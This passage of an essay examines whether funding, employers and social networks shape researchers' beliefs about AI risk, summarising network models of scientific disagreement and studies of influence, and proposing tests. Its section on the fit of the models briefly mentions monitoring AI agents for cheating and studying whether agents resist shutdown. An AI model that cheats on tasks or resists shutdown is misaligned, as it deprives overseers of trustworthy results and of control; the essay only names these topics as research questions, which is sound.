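The fund's grants to outsiders might be more informative. Ahmed found that some computer science professors used the money to take a term off teaching and thought of it as just another grant. They received the money without joining the community, so it would be useful to know whether they became more worried, but nobody seems to have asked them.

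### People who changed employers

Several well-known researchers joined an AI company without becoming less critical of it, contrary to what the incentive explanation predicts. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. Jan Leike resigned the following month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Both had been concerned about AI risk before OpenAI hired them, and they remained concerned after years of good pay.

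Protest resignations are a biased sample of how employees change their minds, though. An employee whose worries fade has no reason to resign or write an open letter, so the public never hears about that change of mind. Employees can also leave without losing much money. Leike joined Anthropic, another laboratory that pays well, within two weeks.

Critics who go into industry don't always soften either. Timnit Gebru remained a critic at Google until she lost her job there. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google also dismissed, joined Hugging Face in 2021, and in 2025 she co-wrote a paper arguing that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. But Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, so this position threatens its business much less than it would threaten OpenAI's.

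Employers have more obvious power over what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI will be had to meet a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its dangers. This can make the published evidence more reassuring than the researchers' own opinions.

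Many people at the laboratories, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, say that the risk is high. This contradicts the simplest incentive explanation, that a salary makes people less afraid. But an AI company can employ people who think AI is dangerous, as long as they also think the company should build it. Transformer describes company leaders arguing that they must move quickly so that less careful people don't build it first. Anthropic and MIRI agree that the danger is grave, but MIRI, which sells no AI, wants development to stop. Money may therefore affect opinions about the remedy more than opinions about the danger. Selection is a good alternative explanation, because someone who wants to halt all development is unlikely to apply for a job at Anthropic.

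### Funders who believed first

Some of the largest donors were persuaded about AI risk before they gave. Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, published a long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012 and declined to recommend the institute to donors. In 2016 he announced that he had changed his mind about AI risk, and Open Philanthropy made it a priority. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, read Yudkowsky's essays and went to meet him before donating. The Future Fund's prizes also suggest that its donors held a belief and were willing to pay someone to correct it.

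Coefficient Giving describes its recent growth in the same way. It says rapid progress in AI shortened its expected timelines, which made its grants more urgent. It also expects other donors to arrive and wants organisations to be ready for them.

But donors may also be influenced by their friends. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that Karnofsky lived with two of OpenAI's researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister. Karnofsky joined Anthropic, which Amodei runs, in 2025. He changed his mind before the money was involved, but he may already have had these friendships. So these cases weaken the incentive explanation but not the network explanation.

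Even a donor who sincerely holds a belief can put pressure on the people who depend on their money. Colleagues discouraged Carla Zoe Cremer from publishing "Democratising Risk", partly out of fear for funding, though she did not know whether the fear was justified. She also wrote that the best predictor of a reviewer's hostility was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism, which suggests that loyalty mattered as well as money. However, Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published a long criticism of the foundation's influence. That article is hard to explain if the foundation punishes all criticism, though it doesn't prove that every grantee feels free to speak.

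Most of this evidence fits Collins's view that money affects ideas only indirectly, through institutions. Donors greatly increased the number of people who could make a living working on one threat model, and those people taught others. A student could then be persuaded by a good argument that she would never have heard without the donors' money. The money would have helped create her belief, even though nobody paid her to hold it.

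### How to separate cause from effect

Fellowships offer the best opportunity to test this. In summer 2026 MATS reviewed all its applications centrally for the first time, instead of having separate groups of mentors review them. Researchers could compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed, since the two groups should be very similar. Suppose both groups put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% when they apply, and two years later the fellows put it at 32% and the rejected applicants at 30%. The fellowship would then account for about two points of the fellows' 12-point rise, and events that affected everyone would account for the rest. If the rejected applicants were still at 20%, the fellowship would account for all 12 points. Some rejected applicants would join other programmes, which would make the fellowship's effect look smaller than it is.

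This would show whether fellowships create belief, but not whether the money does, because fellows also get a mentor and new friends. To separate the two, researchers would have to find people who get the money and stay where they are. That may soon be possible. Coefficient Giving recently approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and some of them may take a grant while remaining in their own departments. Researchers should ask them what they think of AI risk before the first payment arrives, and ask colleagues who did not apply the same question. The answers should be anonymous so that nobody worries about how the foundation will react.

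## Can network structure alone keep communities apart?

Philosophers and economists have built simple mathematical models of how researchers learn from one another. In the best-known models, a community whose members share results with only a few colleagues can disagree for a long time but eventually agrees. Lasting camps require something more, such as distrust of results from people with different beliefs.

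### Zollman's researchers

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal devised the basic model in 1998, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In the model, researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each researcher has a credence, or probability, that the new treatment is better. Those with a credence above 0.5 try it, and the rest use the old one. They then update their credences by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their neighbours in the network. Only trials of the new treatment are informative, so if everyone gives it up when it is in fact better, nobody can discover the mistake.

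In Zollman's example, four researchers have credences of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 that a new treatment is better than the old one. It is better, but the two who try it both get discouraging results, each 1.5 times as likely if the new treatment is worse than if it is better. Once they share these results, even the most optimistic researcher's credence falls from 0.66 to 0.46, and all four abandon the better treatment for good. The chance of this bad luck is 16%. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her credence would have fallen to about 0.56, so she would have run more trials and might have corrected the error.

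Zollman then simulated larger groups, in which researchers either shared results with everyone or formed a ring and shared only with the person on either side. The rings found the better treatment more often but took longer. He also tested every possible network of three to six people. Four of the five most accurate had so few ties that removing any one would have split the group in two, while the five fastest had all or nearly all possible ties. In a sparse network, fewer researchers see any given result, whether it is misleading by chance or points to the better treatment.

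The rings preserved disagreement for longer, but not for ever. Every simulated group ended up agreeing, though sometimes on the worse treatment.

In a 2010 paper, Zollman found that stubborn researchers can protect a good idea in much the same way. He called the ideal "transient diversity", disagreement that lasts long enough for each theory to get a fair trial and then ends. Stubbornness and sparse ties together work worse than either alone because they make the diversity "too stable", according to a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*.

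### How easily the advantage disappears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reruns these simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had assumed that the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, which makes them very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

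The advantage also shrinks when the community is larger or each researcher collects more data. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, rings always found the better treatment and complete networks found it 99.12% of the time. But rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for complete networks, and few communities would want to wait that much longer for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

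Sparse networks therefore help only when the evidence is scarce or ambiguous. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues would rather researchers kept testing both options, or demanded more data before settling on one, than ignored good results. They cite a 2008 experiment in which people searching for high rewards seemed to do better in sparser groups when the search was hard, so the effect may not be limited to computer simulations. Zollman also became more cautious about general advice. In *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus* (2012), he concluded that more contact between people who disagree can bring them closer to agreement and the truth, but does not always do so.

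### Honest researchers who stop listening

Cailin O'Connor, who helped to criticise Zollman's result, also worked on a model in which disagreement can last indefinitely. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall 2017) starts from a dispute over Lyme disease, a bacterial infection that people catch from ticks. Some doctors think the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics, so they treat patients for much longer. Most doctors disagree and point to trials in which long treatment did not help. Both sides want patients to recover and can read the same studies, but the majority consider their opponents quacks, and the minority suspect the majority of serving industry.

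The model is the same as Zollman's except that everyone sees everyone's results, and people trust a result less when its source has very different beliefs from their own. This rule is somewhat reasonable. If Jill thinks the new treatment is probably worse and Ian is sure it is better, she has some reason to think that Ian is bad at judging treatments.

Suppose Ian reports a result E, which bears on the hypothesis H that the new treatment is better. Jill's new credence in H is

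P_new(H) = P(H | E) × P_new(E) + P(H | not E) × P_new(not E)

Here P_new(E) is how confident she is that Ian really got the result he reports:

P_new(E) = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E))

P(E) is how likely Jill thought the result was beforehand, d is the gap between her credence and Ian's, and m is the strength of her distrust, where 0 means she trusts him completely. Together, the two equations imply that Jill's credence moves a fraction 1 − d × m of the distance it would have moved if she had trusted Ian completely. If d × m is 1 or more, his report makes the result no more believable to her than it was before, so her credence doesn't move.

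Let Ian's credence be 0.9 and Jill's 0.3, so that d is 0.6. The new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time. Ian tries it on ten patients and seven recover, which is about five times as likely if the treatment is the better one. This is how Jill responds:

| Jill's distrust | Fraction of the full step | Her new credence |
|---|---|---|
| None (m = 0) | 100% | 0.68 |
| Weak (m = 1) | 40% | 0.45 |
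| Strong (m = 2) | 0% | 0.30 |

O'Connor and Weatherall also consider a version in which Jill suspects that Ian is trying to mislead her. If she strongly distrusts him, his good result lowers her credence to 0.26.

Ian's credence has meanwhile risen to 0.98, widening the gap. Jill's credence is below 0.5, so she keeps using the old treatment and gets no results of her own that could change her mind. Unless somebody with a view closer to hers tries the new treatment, her credence will stay the same however many patients Ian cures.

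Two people can also drift apart while both move towards the truth. If Ian starts at 0.6, Jill starts at 0.3 and m is 2, the same seven recoveries move Ian to 0.88 and Jill to 0.45. Jill took 40% of the full step this time, but because the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, she will take only 14% of it next time.

Stable camps form only when m is greater than 1. A researcher then ignores anyone whose credence differs from hers by 1/m or more, so she can end up ignoring the people running the trials. When m is exactly 1, nobody is completely ignored and the community eventually agrees, but it takes two or three times as long as it would without distrust. In simulations of groups of two to 20 people, across all the settings tried, about half ended in camps, 40% agreed on the better treatment, and 10% agreed on the worse one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these figures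 too seriously, because they depend on the settings, and a single permanent dissenter was enough for a group to count as divided. But camps also formed with several other formulas for distrust, as long as people completely ignored those who disagreed with them enough.

All the agents in this model are honest, see the same data and follow the same rule. They differ only in their starting credences and in the random results of their own trials. Every agent is connected to every other, but distrust weakens some of these ties until the group behaves like two separate networks.

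In the model in *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018), researchers' desire to act as their colleagues do can divide a community permanently, as distrust can, but the remedy would be different. A reviewer whom both sides trust could help people who doubt each other's data, while an anonymous survey might do more for people who privately doubt what their colleagues say in public.

### Do the models fit AI risk?

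These models assume that researchers can test the options repeatedly, as they can in parts of AI safety. For example, two laboratories can try different ways of monitoring agents on thousands of tasks, share the results, and see which method catches more cheating. But nobody can repeatedly test whether a civilisation survives the arrival of superintelligence.

Everyone in both models also agrees on what a result would mean. Jill may doubt that Ian's patients recovered, but she accepts that seven recoveries would favour the treatment. Hinton and LeCun disagree about what the break-in at Hugging Face shows, and neither model can explain that kind of disagreement.

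The field today is closer to the complete network in O'Connor and Weatherall's model than to Zollman's sparse networks. Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers within their own communities, but they can download each other's work on the day it appears.

Isolation may have mattered more in the early 2000s, when the people worried about superintelligence were a small group and most AI researchers ignored them. By talking mainly to each other, they could keep the idea alive until there were systems to test it on. Zollman's rings protect an unpopular treatment in a similar way. But the members of a ring keep running trials that could prove them wrong, so they eventually find out if the new treatment is worse. Early writers on superintelligence had no such trials, so isolation would have protected their idea just as well if it had been false.

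Distrust is easier to find in the field. For example, many people believed METR's report on Anthropic after discounting similar statements from the companies. Some of this distrust is sensible. O'Connor and Weatherall note that their model omits people who mislead on purpose, such as the tobacco industry's research committee in the 1950s. In a different model with biased researchers, a community does better if its members can learn to discount them.

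O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that researchers could instead distrust sources whose results keep differing from most other people's, whatever those sources believe. That would work for a test of shutdown resistance that ten groups have repeated, but not for forecasts of extinction, because there are no results to compare.

One proposal for Lyme disease is to have a neutral group review the evidence. Such a group would be hard to find for AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report* is meant to serve this purpose, but it is led by Yoshua Bengio, whose views on extinction are well known. A review with one leader from each camp might reach more sceptics.

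Distrust can also link unrelated opinions. *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the model to several beliefs and finds that these can become correlated, even among people who use evidence to seek the truth. A researcher who distrusts her opponents about takeover might also reject their figures on data centres' water use. Surveying both camps on a dozen unrelated factual questions could show whether this happens.

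### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Real science offers some evidence that personal networks affect which ideas a field pursues. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at a median age of 61. A program sorted their recent work into 3,076 narrow subfields by topic, without using data on who cited or worked with whom. Azoulay and colleagues compared these with 31,142 similar subfields in which the leading scientist was still alive. Publication in the two groups had followed similar trends before the deaths, which makes the comparison fairly convincing.

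After a scientist's death, papers by former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6% (plausible range about 3% to 15%). Former co-authors had written only about a tenth of the papers, so total output changed little. The number of outsiders' papers among the most-cited 1% of their year rose much more, by about 38%.

Most of these newcomers had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its usual questions but brought in newer ideas, often without citing the dead scientist. Only three of the 452 scientists had recently sat on government funding panels and another three had edited journals, so few could have used those roles to keep outsiders out. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous expert. In subfields where the scientist's work had attracted more citations than the median,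 the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 13%, compared with 4% in the others.

Former co-authors may keep outsiders away after a star scientist's death. In the subfields of the more eminent scientists, the rise in work by outsiders was about 7% where researchers formed tight cliques and 14% where they did not, though this difference could be due to chance. *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network* found that a star's sudden death did not change how former collaborators' networks developed. Their network therefore seems to survive, although they publish less on the old subject.

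The study counted papers and did not survey anyone's beliefs. The newcomers did not generally overturn the subfield's existing views, and they were moving from other subjects, so they published no more in total than before. The study is therefore good evidence that a leader affects who works on a question, but weaker evidence that a leader affects what people conclude.

AI risk also has a few dominant figures, such as Yudkowsky and Christiano. If the field behaves like the life sciences, new ideas should come mainly from outsiders after one of these figures leaves, rather than from loyal colleagues who change their minds. But Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure. In AI risk, an outsider can criticise Yudkowsky in a blog post without a grant or a journal's approval. The field also has far too few leaders for a similar study.

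### Why agreement among friends proves so little

A more direct approach would test whether people adopt their friends' beliefs about AI. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows why this usually fails. If an unrecorded trait affects both who becomes friends and what they later believe, observation cannot separate selection from influence without strong extra assumptions.

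Suppose 2,000 people with no worries about AI move to a city. Half of them love long abstract arguments and half don't, but nobody records who is in which half. Everyone makes one friend from their own half. Each year, among the people not yet worried about an AI takeover, 50% of those who love such arguments become worried, as do 10% of those who don't. Their friends have no effect on whether they become worried.

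After one year, a researcher picks out the people who are still not worried and follows them for another year:

| Friend after one year | People not yet worried | Become worried in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Worried | 340 | 134 (39%) |
| Not worried | 1,060 | 206 (19%) |

Having a worried friend seems to double a person's chance of becoming worried, even though neither has influenced the other. The friend's worry is only a sign that both people love abstract arguments.

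This is a problem for the obvious test, which is to record what people believe before and after they join a community. Dated records can show that people disagreed before they met, but a shared trait could still have led them to agree later. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that friends often share surroundings, which could change all their minds at once.

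Some researchers hoped that one-sided friendships would solve the problem. If Rosa calls Owen a friend but he doesn't call her one, he should influence her more than she influences him. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 5,000 networks of 400 people with no influence. In about 77% of them, the apparent influence was still stronger in the expected direction, compared with about half for an unbiased test.

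The opposite mistake is also possible. In another simulation, people simply copied their friends' choices, and most of their friends were of their own social type. One choice eventually became more common among one type, and later in the same run the pattern reversed. Philosophers could likewise come to fear an AI takeover more than engineers do merely because philosophers mostly talk to other philosophers. An observer would probably attribute the difference to their training, although chance might have made the engineers more fearful instead.

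### Tests that could separate the explanations

One partial solution, which Shalizi and Thomas mention, is to compare a person's friends with other people who are just as similar to her but could not have influenced her. The records this requires may already exist. A researcher could compare Rosa's beliefs with those of her housemates and those of people who moved into the house after she left. Both groups chose the house, so they probably share whatever attracts people to it. If Rosa's beliefs are closer to those of her housemates, the difference is likely to come from living together. The later residents would have to state their beliefs on arrival, before the house could change them.

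It would be better to assign housemates at random. The MATS fellowship could do this because it provides housing, and its organisers could ask fellows for their estimates of AI risk before they arrive. Suppose fellows whose housemates arrived with an average estimate of 40% finish the programme at 26% on average, while those whose housemates arrived at 10% finish at 20%. Unrecorded traits would be an unlikely explanation, because chance decided who lived with whom. Each ten-point difference in the housemates' average estimate would have moved a fellow's own estimate by about two points. If both groups finished at 23%, whatever changed their minds, such as the programme itself or the year's news, must have affected everyone.

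If fellows' final estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, reliably detecting a difference of six points takes about 180 people in each group, and more if housemates end up thinking alike. The organisers would probably have to combine several years of fellows. Finding no effect after ten weeks would also not rule out influence from a ten-year friendship.

The United States has long allocated many of its skilled-worker visas by lottery, which could show how moving to a new city affects people's views. Researchers could survey AI engineers living abroad who had job offers in the Bay Area, and compare those who won a visa with those who lost. Winners would get new friends, a new employer and different news at once, so this test would measure the effect of the place as a whole. Combined with the housing lottery, it would give some idea of how much of that effect comes from the people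 someone lives with.

Testing whether distrust keeps the communities apart requires a separate experiment. A well-known sceptic and a well-known pessimist could run a study together, for example on whether AI agents resist being shut down. Other researchers would all read the same results, but at first half would hear only about the sceptic's part in the study and half only about the pessimist's. If sceptical readers change their estimates by five points when they hear about the sceptic and two when they hear about the pessimist, they are giving their opponent's evidence about 40% of the weight they give their ally's. If they change their estimates by the same amount in both cases, distrust of the source is not what keeps the communities apart.
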